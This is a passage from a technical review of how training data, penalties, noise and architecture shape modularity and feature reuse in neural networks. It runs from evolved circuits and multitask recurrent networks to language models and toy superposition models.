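*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) shows a typical pair of circuits. The one that evolved under G₁ alone has ten gates and no clear modules. The one that evolved under both goals has eleven gates in three modules: an XOR for each pair of inputs, and a small final module that evolution rewires whenever the goal switches. Both XOR modules are reused across the two goals. The extra gate suggests why a fixed goal doesn't preserve this design. Non-modular solutions are more numerous and usually score better, and there are so many possible links between two modules that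 at least one nearly always improves the score.

### A version that can be solved by hand

To find out why alternating goals work, Kashtan and colleagues replaced the circuits with a matrix A that turns an input vector v into an output vector Av. Its fitness is

F(A) = F₀ − ε‖A‖² − ‖Av − u‖²

where F₀ is a constant, u is the desired output, and ε is a small price on the size of the matrix entries. A modular matrix has nonzero entries only in blocks along its diagonal, so that each group of outputs depends on its own group of inputs.

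In an example with two inputs and two outputs, the first goal is to turn (1, 1) into (1, 1). The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) does this and is modular, but the penalty on its entries is 2ε. A matrix with ½ in all four places also does it, with a penalty of only ε, so the best solution mixes the inputs. The second goal is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1), and the best solution is again a mixed matrix, with rows (½, −½) and (−½, ½).

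Neither of these mixed matrices satisfies the other goal. The first goal requires the entries in the first row to sum to 1, and the second requires their difference to be 1. Only (1, 0) meets both requirements, and the same reasoning gives (0, 1) for the second row. When the goals alternate, the matrix moves toward each line of solutions in turn and ends up near their intersection, which is the modular solution.

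The model also shows why shared subproblems matter. Suppose the second goal were instead to turn (1, −1) into (0, 1). The only matrix that satisfied both goals would then have rows (½, ½) and (1, 0), which is not modular. Two goals determine all four entries, and whether the resulting matrix is modular depends on whether the goals break down into the same parts.

Alternating between goals also speeds up the search. Kashtan and colleagues let A climb the slope of the fitness function, much as gradient descent follows the slope of a training loss. Under one goal, A quickly reaches the line of solutions, but then only the small penalty ε moves it along the line, so the remaining time grows as 1/ε. With two goals, output errors move it the whole way. In the earlier circuit simulations, the speedup grew roughly as the 0.7th power of the time evolution needed under a fixed goal, so for a goal that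 took 100 times as long, the speedup was about 25 times as large.

The goals do not need to change over time in this model. If they switch quickly, only the average fitness matters, and that average is the same as when A trains on a shuffled mixture of both goals. Under the first goal alone, the two inputs are always equal, and the second goal adds cases in which they differ. The result is therefore closely related to Dorrell and colleagues' condition on which input combinations must occur. It also has a similar limit, in that the proportions of the two goals hardly matter unless one goal is so rare that its effect is comparable to ε.

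The argument is weaker for a large nonlinear network, which may be able to satisfy both goals in many ways. The linear model does not guarantee that training will produce a modular solution.

### Attempts to repeat the effect

In 2022, participants in AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, tried to replicate the neural-network half of the 2005 study. They evolved networks on the same retina task, but with a simpler rule for choosing which ones to copy. The networks did not become modular under either fixed or alternating goals, even when the participants varied the mutation rate, population size and selection rule. The replication was not exact, so it doesn't refute the original result, but an effect that general should have survived such small changes.

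The team's explanation was that repeated switching between the same two goals rewards networks tuned to that switch, which need not be modular. They proposed drawing goals from a large set and never repeating one, so that only the subproblems stayed constant. They had not tested this, and their search may simply have been unable to find modular solutions.

One person then tried a version of the proposal with gradient descent. The network's input was two handwritten digits, x and y, side by side. In the fixed condition, it had to output x + y for 100 passes through the data. In the varying condition, it had to output ax + by, where a and b were nonzero whole numbers between −8 and 8 that changed every ten passes. The network never received a and b as inputs. For the last ten passes, a and b were both 1, so both conditions ended with the same task.

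To measure modularity, the experimenter kept one digit fixed, replaced the other with a random one, and compared the activations before and after:

distance = |v − w| / √(|v||w|)

Here v and w are the two activation vectors. A lower distance counts as more modular, because replacing one digit should leave the other digit's module unchanged. The distance averaged about 0.68 with the fixed goal and 0.55 with varying goals, which is the direction Kashtan and Alon would predict.

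This evidence is weak, however, because there were only about four runs per condition, and some of those with varying goals failed to learn at all. The distance can also fall without any change in modularity, for example if the neurons have larger constant activations that don't depend on either digit. An ablation test would be more informative, because in a modular network, removing the neurons for the left digit should leave the right digit's contribution to the sum intact.

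### Rules that depend on context

In those experiments the goal changed without notice, but a network can also receive a signal indicating which rule applies. Johnston and Fusi (2024), in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, give the example of a shopper who judges the same fruit differently depending on whether it is for today or for later in the week.

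A small example shows why context can produce modules. Let a, b and c each be 1 or −1. The right answer is a in the first context, where c = 1, and b in the second, where c = −1. No weighted sum of a, b and c puts all eight cases on the right side of a threshold, because the first context requires more weight on a than on b and the second requires the reverse. Two ReLU neurons are enough to solve it:

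h₁ = max(0, a + c),  h₂ = max(0, b − c)

In the first context, h₂ is always 0, and h₁ is 2 or 0 depending on a. In the second, h₁ is always 0, and h₂ is 2 or 0 depending on b. The sum h₁ + h₂ is 2 when the answer is 1 and 0 when it is −1. The two units show a double dissociation, since deleting h₁ ruins performance in the first context but doesn't affect the second, and deleting h₂ does the opposite.

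Johnston and Fusi trained networks with one hidden layer on rules of this kind. The typical stimulus had three binary variables that mattered for the decision, four that did not, and two that marked the context. In each context the network learned between one and twenty yes-or-no classifications. The form of the input also varied. It ranged from low-dimensional, with a separate dimension for each variable, to high-dimensional, where each input number stood for a particular combination of values, as if one responded only to green squares and another only to red circles.

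They used two scores. The first is the fraction of neurons that are active in one context and nearly silent in the other. The second looks for separate subspaces by comparing the overlap in activity between the two contexts with the overlap when the stimuli are split by some other variable. This comparison is needed because a completely unstructured code separates every variable in this sense, not just context.

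| Input | Few tasks per context | Many tasks per context |
|---|---|---|
| Low-dimensional | Separate neurons | Separate neurons |
| High-dimensional | No modules | Separate subspaces, mixed neurons |

Whether single neurons specialised depended on the form of the input, not the number of tasks. Subspaces could separate with either form, but with high-dimensional input this required enough tasks. Both scores measure activity, so they identify candidate modules that a removal test would have to confirm.

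More tasks help because they rule out alternatives to splitting by context. In the example above, the network could instead have used different neurons for a = 1 and a = −1, because a weighted sum also solves the problem within each of those halves. If a second task has the answer b in the first context and the opposite of b in the second, splitting by a no longer works, but splitting by b still does. A third task, with the answer a in the first context and the opposite of a in the second, rules out splitting by b and leaves only the split by context. Johnston and Fusi calculated that the alternatives become rarer as tasks are added, and rarer still when more variables matter for the decision. In simulations with low-dimensional input, the separation of subspaces followed the same pattern.

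With high-dimensional input, a weighted sum can solve the whole problem from the start, so the network does not need to divide it. Separate subspaces still appear because the required answers have a simple structure once there are enough of them, and the hidden layer takes on that structure.

Most inputs fall between the two extremes. Johnston and Fusi divided intermediate inputs into a low-dimensional and a high-dimensional component, trained networks on each component alone, and compared how fast they learned. In networks trained on the full input, specialised neurons began to disappear at about the point where the high-dimensional component became faster to learn from. Variables that don't affect the answer shifted this point. They add more combinations to learn about, which slows learning from combinations, so networks with four irrelevant variables kept their modules over a wider range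 of inputs than networks with none.

Modules made some later learning faster. Networks with low-dimensional input more quickly learned a new task in the old contexts and a new context that reused the rules of an old one. Networks with unstructured codes more easily learned an unrelated context with new rules. The January 2026 revision, *When and why modular representations emerge*, retains the requirement for low-dimensional input and presents context-dependent behaviour as one instance of complex behaviour.

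### Twenty tasks in one network

Saha and colleagues trained their recurrent networks on eleven tasks from a larger set of twenty. In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained single networks of 256 neurons on all twenty, in random order. The tasks have overlapping demands. Several require holding a stimulus in memory, several require a decision between two stimuli, and some require a response in the direction opposite the stimulus.

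For each task, Yang and colleagues calculated every neuron's task variance, which is how much its activation varies across stimuli within that task. They grouped neurons with similar variance profiles across the tasks and found about 15 clusters in their example network. Silencing the clusters one at a time showed that they seldom corresponded to individual tasks. One cluster was specialised for the whole family of opposite-direction tasks. Another was active both in tasks with an immediate decision and in tasks where the network had to remember one stimulus to compare it with a second.

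The network uses both separate and shared groups of neurons for two of the tasks. In both tasks, it receives two types of stimuli at once and must base its decision on only one, the first type in task 1 and the second in task 2. Most of the neurons involved fell into three groups, active mainly in task 1, mainly in task 2, or equally in both. Silencing the task 1 group made the network fail task 1 but didn't affect its performance on the other tasks. Silencing the shared group impaired all the decision tasks. The two task-specific groups select the relevant stimulus, and the shared group makes the decision.

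Such clusters appeared mostly in networks whose activation function has no upper limit. The tanh networks had few clusters, but Saha and colleagues reanalysed this kind of network in 2026 and found separate subspaces using rotation and linear maps.

Reused parts can also let a network combine old abilities. Yang and colleagues gave each task its own input signal, which specified the rule to follow. They then replaced the signal for "respond in the opposite direction after a delay" with the signal for "opposite direction", plus the one for "respond after a delay", minus the one for "respond". The networks performed the delayed opposite task well, as if the difference between the last two signals meant "add a delay". The same arithmetic failed for a family of tasks about whether two stimuli match, so the networks had learned only some of the relationships between the tasks.

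Tasks learned by the same recurrent network may share patterns of change over time. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) looked for such patterns, which they call dynamical motifs. One motif is a ring attractor, a closed loop of activation states on which the network tends to stay. The network can store an angle as a position on the loop, and tasks that involved remembering an angle used the same ring. Other motifs divide the possible states into regions that lead to different decisions.

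Driscoll and colleagues found that the motifs matched subtasks shared by the training tasks. When activations could not be negative, clusters of neurons carried out the motifs, and silencing a cluster impaired the tasks that depended on its motif. A memory motif carried out by such a cluster is therefore both modular and reused across tasks. Networks could also learn a new task quickly by recombining existing motifs. These results suggest that a network's parts correspond to the operations that recur across its tasks, so adding a task to the training data need not add a module.

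### How many tasks make a variable reusable

A ring attractor is useful for many tasks because it stores the angle itself rather than the output for one task. *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) shows how many tasks a network must perform before it has to represent the underlying variables.

Suppose that a stimulus has D variables, which form a point x. The network sees x only through noisy observations, which may also be scrambled by an unknown nonlinear function. It has to say on which side of several boundaries the point lies, with boundary i defined by cᵢ·x = bᵢ. If the network is optimal, its output for each boundary is the correct probability given the observations so far. With cᵢ of length one, noise of size σ, and t observations whose best estimate of x is μ, that probability is

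ŷᵢ = Φ( √t (cᵢ·μ − bᵢ) / σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula can be run backwards. An output of 84%, for instance, means that the estimate lies one standard error, σ/√t, beyond the boundary. Each output thus gives the distance from μ to one line or plane, and D such distances in independent directions are enough to locate μ.

An optimal network with at least D suitable tasks must therefore contain an estimate of every variable, even though no task has any of them as its output. If the output function is a sigmoid or similar, a linear readout can approximately recover the estimate. Guaranteeing that the variables also lie along orthogonal directions requires far more than D tasks, with randomly chosen boundaries that cover all directions about equally. The proof depends on the noise, because without it the correct outputs would all be 0 or 1 and would show only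 which side of each boundary a point is on, not how far it is from the boundary.

Vafidis and colleagues confirmed these predictions in trained recurrent networks. The variables could be read out linearly, including for new stimuli, once there were at least as many tasks as variables, and their directions became orthogonal with more tasks. In GPT-2-style transformers, the directions were orthogonal with only as many tasks as variables. The result also held when the variables were correlated. Individual neurons in the recurrent networks still responded to mixtures of variables, so the variables were separated by subspace rather than by neuron.

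Whether the network counts as modular here depends on which functions we consider. Nearly every random boundary depends on all the variables, so removing the subspace for one variable would harm almost every task, but the other variables could still be read out. The network would then be modular with respect to variables but not tasks, because the tasks reuse the same subspaces.

### What sharing costs

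A network usually learns tasks faster when they share representations, because it can use what it learned for one task on the next. However, Musslick and Cohen (2021), in *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*, argue that sharing representations also makes tasks hard to do at the same time.

Suppose a network is shown a coloured word and has learned both to say the colour aloud and to press a key for the colour. The efficient solution is a single representation of colour connected to both speech and the hand. If the network must then say the colour while pressing a key for the word, activating the colour representation for speech also sends a signal to the hand, where it conflicts with the signal from the word. Separate representations of colour for speech and for the hand would avoid the conflict, but the network would have to learn the same thing twice.

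On this account, sharing features across tasks works well when a network always performs one task at a time, but separating the tasks is better when it must perform several at once. Modularity would then depend on which tasks occur together in the training data, as well as which tasks occur at all. Similarly, Han and colleagues suggest that text calling for several kinds of reasoning at once pushes a large language model to keep them apart.

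Sharing can also cause trouble when a network learns tasks one after another, because training on the second may overwrite what the first one needs. Yang and colleagues trained some networks in sequence, with a method that protects the weights most important for earlier tasks. Most neurons now took part in both of the tasks with two types of stimulus, and the separate groups nearly vanished. Networks in which only some of the weights could change showed similar mixing, so the order of the data was not the only cause, and a restriction on learning may be enough.

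Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, compared networks with and without built-in separation between tasks. The networks learned where six plants belonged on a circular dial in summer and in winter, with a fixed angle between each plant's two positions. They then learned six new plants, for which the angle was the same, slightly different or very different, and were finally given the first set again. One type of network had a single group of 50 neurons, and the other had two groups of 25, one for each set of plants.

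Separate groups protected the first task better, but mainly in networks that started from small weights, which tend to develop low-dimensional activations. In these networks, activations for related tasks also stayed aligned while those for dissimilar tasks moved apart, a pattern that was weaker in the single-group network. With large initial weights, the two designs behaved much alike. Low dimensionality also mattered in Johnston and Fusi's experiments, but there it was a property of the input. Korte and colleagues changed the initial weights, which affect training in other ways too, so they do not attribute the difference to dimensionality alone. Since they imposed the two groups themselves, the experiment shows when separation is useful, but not whether the data would have produced it.

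### Reuse across tasks and languages in language models

A language model trains on one task, predicting the next token, but the text contains many implicit tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) compares two of them in GPT-2 Medium. In one, the model must identify who received something in a sentence with two names. In the other, it reads a list of coloured objects and must give the colour of one of them. The model uses components called attention heads to move information between words. About 78% of the heads that mattered were the same for both tasks, although the tasks have little in common on the surface.

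Merullo and colleagues also used the overlap to correct a failure on the colour task. The model answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, and four heads that helped on the name task were not behaving as they did there. Making them do so raised accuracy to 93.7%. The heads therefore perform an operation that transfers between tasks, apparently ruling out the wrong candidates. This does not show whether they form a module, because a component used in two tasks might be needed in all of them.

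Han and colleagues ablated neurons in larger models and found both reuse and modularity. Tasks in the same domain relied on some of the same neurons, and overwriting those neurons did little harm to performance in other domains.

Multilingual models offer a test of feature reuse, because inputs in different languages can have the same meaning but almost no tokens in common. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the opposite of small is" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, the same features represented smallness and the idea of an opposite, while other features identified the language and led to the right word for "large". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for opposites and activated features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in each language. They could also change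 the language of the answer without changing whether the model gave an opposite or a synonym. A feature can therefore be used in several languages and still be separable from the features that determine the language of the answer. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in this model as in a smaller one, so reuse also depends on something other than the data.

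Grammar shows a similar pattern. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched two eight-billion-parameter models for features that represent concepts such as number, gender and tense. Many of the features were active across several languages. Removing only these shared features reduced classifiers' accuracy on the grammatical concepts to nearly chance in all the languages. This is good evidence that the models reuse features across languages, but showing that the features form a module would also require showing that other concepts survive the removal.

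The balance of languages in the training data can change how much a model shares between them. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, made a copy of a language by giving every token a second, unrelated code. The original and the copy have the same grammar and meanings but no tokens in common, so a model has to learn how they correspond. When one of them dominated the training data, the model represented the two more similarly than when they were equally frequent. With a large enough model or long enough training, a 90/10 split even gave better performance in both languages than a 50/50 split.

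One plausible explanation is that a model with ample data in both languages can learn each separately, while a model that sees little of the second does better by mapping it onto what it has learned from the first. This fits the trade-off Musslick and Cohen describe, in which sharing speeds up learning. If so, balancing a dataset could reduce reuse.

For real languages, the evidence is less clear. Schäfer and colleagues found that rare languages still benefited from common ones, but could not establish that the imbalance caused the benefit. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of real languages and found nearly identical representations across languages, with language-specific processing emerging in the later layers. Unlike the artificial copies, real languages share names,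 numbers and borrowed words, which may help a model align them even when no language dominates.

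## Causes other than data: activation functions, penalties and noise

Changing how a network trains can change how modular it becomes, even when the training data stays the same. In Saha and colleagues' work, a softplus network and a tanh network learned the same tasks about equally well, but only the softplus network used separate neurons for different tasks. This is a serious objection to the claim that data determines modularity. The objection is stronger if these other causes create divisions that have no basis in the data than if they bring out divisions that the data already favors.

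### An L1 penalty on five arithmetic rules

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, gave networks two seven-digit binary numbers, a and b, and trained them to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) at once. Each calculation had its own outputs, but all five shared three hidden layers of 300 neurons. The conditions differed only in the strength of an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the training loss.

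They then estimated how much each rule's outputs would change without a given weight. If pᵣ is the share of a weight's importance that belongs to rule r, the weight scores

z = (Σᵣ pᵣ² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

A weight's score, z, is 1 if the weight matters to only one rule, 0.375 if it matters equally to two, and 0 if it matters equally to all five. The modularity score for a block of weights is the average of z, with more important weights counting for more.

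Across 30 runs per condition, the median score in the deepest block was 0.277 without the penalty, 0.481 with a weak penalty and 0.883 with a moderate one. A weight would score about 0.88 if 95% of its importance belonged to one rule and the rest to another. Doubling the moderate penalty did not raise the score further, and the first block's score hardly changed at any penalty strength.

To check that these scores reflected function, Shi and colleagues kept only the weights that mattered most to one rule and set the rest to zero. Under the moderate penalty, the reduced network performed that rule almost as well as the full network and did worse on the other rules. This shows that a small part of the network is enough to perform one rule, but not that the network could still perform the other four without that part.

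### Why L1 separates and L2 does not

An L2 penalty, which adds the squares of the weights, had a much weaker effect in the same networks. The reason is visible in a single weight w that the data alone would set to c. With an L1 penalty of strength λ, training minimises

½(w − c)² + λ|w|

and the best w is zero whenever c is between −λ and λ. Outside that range, the penalty moves w towards zero by λ. If the penalty is λw² instead, the best w is c/(1 + 2λ), which is smaller than c but never zero unless c is.

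Suppose that without a penalty, a neuron would have a weight of 1 towards one rule and 0.1 towards another, and that λ is 0.2. L1 changes the weights to 0.8 and 0, so the neuron now serves only one rule. L2 changes them to about 0.71 and 0.07, so the neuron still serves both rules in the same proportion.

However, L1 doesn't always remove the weights a task doesn't need. Shi and colleagues' proof that it finds the right weights requires that the features a task needs are not too strongly correlated with those it doesn't. Suppose the right answer is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, and a third feature x₃ has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. One unit of weight on x₃ can then stand in for 0.6 on x₁ and 0.6 on x₂. This lowers the total weight from 1.2 to 1, so L1 favors putting some weight on x₃, although the task doesn't need it. Here, L1 leaves x₃ out only if the correlation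 is below 0.5.

The penalty's effect therefore depends partly on the data. It also depends on the earlier layers, because the features are a layer's activations, and the earlier layers affect how these correlate. Shi and colleagues suggest that the deepest block separates most because the earlier layers have already made the rules easier to tell apart. The proof applies to a linear approximation of the network, and the experiments didn't vary the correlations in the data, so the effect of those correlations is still a prediction.

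There is also some evidence that the division into rules exists without the penalty, which sharpens it. Shi and colleagues fed the output of the addition part into the multiplication part and obtained a(a + b) without retraining. This worked even in networks trained without a penalty, although their parts were larger and more diffuse.

Another experiment multiplied one rule's share of the loss by five, which is similar to making that rule more common in the training data. The effect depended on which rule was emphasised. Emphasising ab or a(a + b) improved accuracy on all five rules, while emphasising a² or b² improved accuracy on that rule but reduced it on the others. Emphasising a + b reduced accuracy on all five, including a + b itself.

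### Costs on connections

A related explanation from biology is that modularity arises from connection costs, meaning the resources needed to build and maintain connections. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) found that selecting simulated networks for lower connection costs produced modules even in an environment that never changed, so the changing goals that Kashtan and Alon had proposed as the cause are not necessary. The two explanations are compatible, because modules can speed up adaptation to new goals only once some exist. Clune and colleagues suggest that connection costs produce the first modules and that selection for adaptability then adds to them.

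Changing goals are also a less dependable cause of modularity. According to *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (2015), they produce modules only at certain rates of change, and not in some types of network. This may help explain why the AI Safety Camp team could not reproduce the effect.

A structured task can also fail to produce a structured network when connections aren't penalized. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, evolved networks on problems whose solutions combine smaller solutions in stages. The networks became hierarchical only when there was a penalty on connections (a "connection cost"), which also made them modular and faster to adapt to new environments. The later journal version includes the caveat that having few connections might explain some or all of the faster adaptation.

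Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) used a similar penalty with gradient descent in *Seeing is Believing*. They assigned each neuron a position in space and penalised connections in proportion to their length. On many simple tasks, the trained networks had modules visible in a drawing of the network.

### Noise that grows with activity

The noise in biological neurons tends to increase with their firing rate. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete added this kind of noise to artificial networks. The task had four independent inputs and four outputs, each a different nonlinear function of one input. A network could solve it with four separate channels or by mixing the inputs in its early layers and unmixing them later.

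Each neuron's noise had a variance proportional to |h|^α, where h is the neuron's activation. With α = 0, the noise was the same at every level of activity and the networks stayed mixed. With α = 1 (as in the Poisson statistics of some real neurons) or α = 2, the weights formed four clusters, one per input.

The difference follows from how much error the noise causes. In a network with one hidden layer, noise of strength σ adds on average

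σ² Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ² |hⱼ|^α

to the squared error, where Wᵢⱼ is the weight from hidden neuron j to output i. When α is 0, this is just an L2 penalty on the output weights, which doesn't discourage mixing because rotations leave it unchanged. When α is larger, a neuron's activity adds to the price of its outgoing weights, and mixed neurons can become more expensive. Penalising this quantity directly produced the same modules without any noise.

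The activation function also affects modularity. Linear networks stayed mixed on a simpler task even with α = 2, and tanh and sigmoid networks became less modular than ReLU networks because their activations level off. Dropout, a common training technique that turns off random neurons, has the same effect as noise with α = 2 and also produced modules. Lange and colleagues earlier found that dropout greatly increased modularity, while penalties on weights had modest effects.

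Qian and colleagues found that an L1 penalty made wiring sparse but not modular. This seems to contradict Shi and colleagues, but the two groups measured different things. Shi and colleagues scored how many rules each weight serves, while Qian and colleagues looked for clusters in the weights, using a method that becomes unstable when many neurons fall silent. Sparse wiring can also fail to be modular. For example, if two inputs are always equal and each has to be copied to its own output, the network needs only two links, but both may start from the same input.

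The modules that noise produced matched the structure of the task. When the task required mixing two of the four inputs before applying the functions, the first layer formed three clusters and the later layers formed four. When the mixing had to come at the end, only the last layer mixed. This noise therefore seems to reveal divisions that the task supports, unless it is so strong that the network learns the task poorly.

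The data must also contain enough examples to show the division. Qian and colleagues found that the number of examples needed for modules to appear grew exponentially with the number of independent inputs, D. To learn that an output ignores an input, a network with no prior knowledge has to compare examples that are close together in all D dimensions. If each input's range divides into m intervals short enough for such comparisons, the number needed is roughly

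N ≈ βD·m^D

where β allows for imprecise estimates. With m = 4, this gives 32β examples for two inputs, 1,024β for four and about 25,000β for six. A network that knew in advance which input each output uses would need only about as many examples as a task with one input. The penalty makes the network prefer a modular solution, but it doesn't reduce the amount of data needed to find one.

### Training methods that impose modules

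Some researchers choose the modules themselves. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) divided layers into blocks of neurons and added a training reward for keeping weight within blocks. They measured modularity as the share of squared weight that links neurons in the same block. In an ordinary image classifier, the best division they found into two blocks scored about 0.6, where chance would give 0.5. A small transformer trained with the reward learned modular addition (sums that wrap around like hours on a clock) with almost no weight between blocks.

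The separate wiring did not produce more separate functions. In image classifiers, individual blocks specialised in particular classes, but so did arbitrary blocks of networks trained without the reward. In the language model Gemma, blocks barely specialised by type of chemistry question with or without the reward, and the model trained with it performed worse. Golechha and colleagues had drawn the blocks arbitrarily, so nothing in the data determined what each should do.

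The reward made circuits smaller. A circuit is the subset of a network's parts that carries out a given behavior. On ten classes of images, circuits in ordinary networks had on average 61% more parameters than those in networks trained with the reward. The links between blocks made up only 0.37% of all parameters, so removing them can't account for the difference. The computation itself must have changed.

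Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided neurons into blocks and kept only the most active block on for each image. One term in the loss rewards a decisive choice for each image, and another rewards using all the blocks equally often. Neither uses the image's class. With 100 classes and four blocks, the choice of block carried 0.649 nats of information about the class, out of a possible 1.386. The figure was 0.036 for an ordinary network and 0.049 for one trained to keep its weights inside blocks. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

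The data clearly influenced what each block did. Classes from the same broad group, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a block about three times as often as expected by chance. But the experimenters chose the number of blocks and their equal use, whether or not the images fall naturally into four equal groups. Competition in the first fully connected layer lowered accuracy, apparently because the classes still depended on the same features there.

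Removal tests showed a weaker effect than the information scores. In the main layer of the network with competition, removing a block lowered accuracy by 22.4 points on the classes that used it most and by 11.4 points on the others. The gap was almost the same in an ordinary network, where the drops were 32.2 and 21.6 points. The gap was clearly larger with competition only in the next layer, at 18.2 points compared with 6.8 in the ordinary network.

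Gradient routing goes furthest, because it uses labels on the data to decide where the network learns from each example. In *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), every example passes through the whole network as usual, but when training computes how to adjust the weights, a mask blocks adjustments outside the region chosen for that example.

Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct the images from them. They routed digits 0 to 4 to one half of these numbers and digits 5 to 9 to the other, with a penalty that discouraged unnecessary activity. A new decoder given only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9 but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Ordinary training would be unlikely to separate these groups, because a network trained on only one of them can reconstruct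 the other well, so the two can share most of their features. The method creates the division, and the network probably has to learn some features twice.

The result is different when the routed examples belong to a natural group. Cloud and colleagues trained a language model while routing only the word "California" to a single dimension of its activations. That dimension also became associated with Oregon, Texas, Sacramento and other related words. They call this absorption. Once a region contains a useful feature, the network also uses it on related text and is less likely to learn it elsewhere. The labels therefore determined where the module formed, but its contents also depended on relationships in the text.

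Cloud and colleagues also routed 20 words related to virology to a small set of neurons in a language model with 0.7 billion parameters, then deleted those neurons. The deletion raised the model's loss by 1.7 on specialised biology text and by 1.9 on ordinary web text. After a short repair on ordinary text and retraining on two biology documents, the loss was still 0.18 higher on the biology text and 0.03 higher on the web text. The ordinary abilities were thus easy to restore, but the neurons were not strictly a module, because deleting them initially raised the loss on both kinds of text.

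### In what sense data determines the structure

The training data limits which networks give the right answers and affects how strongly their internal features vary together. Penalties, noise and the activation function give some of those networks a lower total loss than others. In Kashtan and colleagues' matrix example, the penalty decided the outcome when there was one goal but not when there were two. Large networks are usually closer to the one-goal case, because many different sets of weights fit the same data.

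Data therefore determines which separations can be useful, while architecture and training determine whether they appear and at what level (single neurons, subspaces or clusters of weights). Architecture can also impose a separation that the data neither requires nor rules out. Qian and colleagues trained networks on a bell-shaped function of two inputs, using only examples in which both inputs had the same sign. Networks that initially processed the inputs separately usually got the opposite-sign cases right too, while fully connected networks did not. But in two or three runs out of 20, a network with separate channels learned a different function that fit the training examples equally well and was wrong elsewhere.

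The evidence for this reading comes mostly from small networks. Dorrell and colleagues varied both the combinations in the data and the strength of the penalties, and Qian and colleagues varied the number of examples under two different penalties. Shi and colleagues kept the data fixed. The claim about levels has even less support, which comes mainly from the softplus and tanh networks. Johnston and Fusi's experiments suggest that the form of the input can also influence the level. For language models, a proper test would be to train the same model on several data mixtures, each with several penalties, and compare the effects of removing the same candidate modules.

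## How rare and correlated features share limited space

Dorrell and colleagues' theorem assumes a layer with more neurons than variables, so every variable can have its own neuron. Language models don't have that much room. As Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Llama 3 8B has a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens but predicts the next token from activations with only 4,096 dimensions. A network with fewer dimensions than features can leave some features out or let their directions overlap.

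Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied how networks fit features into limited space by letting them overlap, which they called superposition. The idea was older, but they demonstrated it in trained networks whose features they knew in advance. Overlap causes interference, meaning that reading one feature also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is active at the same time. The amount of interference depends on how often features are active and which ones are active together, and both are properties of the training data.

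### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features, f₁ and f₂. Each is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, independently of the other. The network has to compress them into a single number h and then recover both from it. The loss is the average squared error, summed over the two features.

One option is to keep only the first feature, so that h = f₁. The network then recovers f₁ exactly and outputs a constant for f₂. The best constant is the average of f₂, p, which gives an expected squared error of p(1 − p).

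The other option is to store the features in opposite directions, h = f₁ − f₂, and read them back with two ReLUs, max(0, h) and max(0, −h).

| f₁, f₂ | Probability | h | Outputs | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | p² | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

Only the last row contains an error, so the average error from sharing is 2p². This is smaller than the average error from keeping only one feature, p(1 − p), when p is below one third. If each feature is active in one example out of ten, the average error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.09 with only one feature kept. If each is active in one example out of a hundred, the error with sharing is about 50 times smaller.

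The exact threshold depends on whether each option may add constants and rescale its output. The comparison above allows a constant when the network keeps one feature but not when two features share space. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works the same example without constants for either option. Keeping one feature then gives a loss of p, and the threshold rises to one half. It is also one half if both options may add constants and rescale their outputs. In all three versions, sharing gives the lower loss when the features are rare enough.

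The ReLU is essential because a linear readout of f₁ cannot remove the −f₂ in h. Shi, Li and colleagues show that the best linear readout explains half the variance of each feature no matter how rare the features are, while the ReLU readout explains nearly all of it when p is small. A linear probe, a simple model trained to read a property from activations, can therefore score poorly on a feature that the network stores well.

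If two correlated features are active together with probability q, storing them in opposite directions along one dimension gives an expected loss of 2q, regardless of p. Features that never occur together can therefore share a dimension without loss. If they always occur together, opposite directions cancel every time and the network loses both features, but storing them in the same direction loses nothing.

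The error occurs when both features are active, which is one of the corners in Dorrell and colleagues' condition. A network that is short of space can't avoid errors, so for such a network this corner matters only in proportion to how often it occurs.

### Frequent features get more room

Elhage and colleagues trained larger versions of this network on artificial features, each of which was usually zero and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. If wᵢ is the direction of feature i, the network's output for that feature is

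x′ᵢ = ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ )

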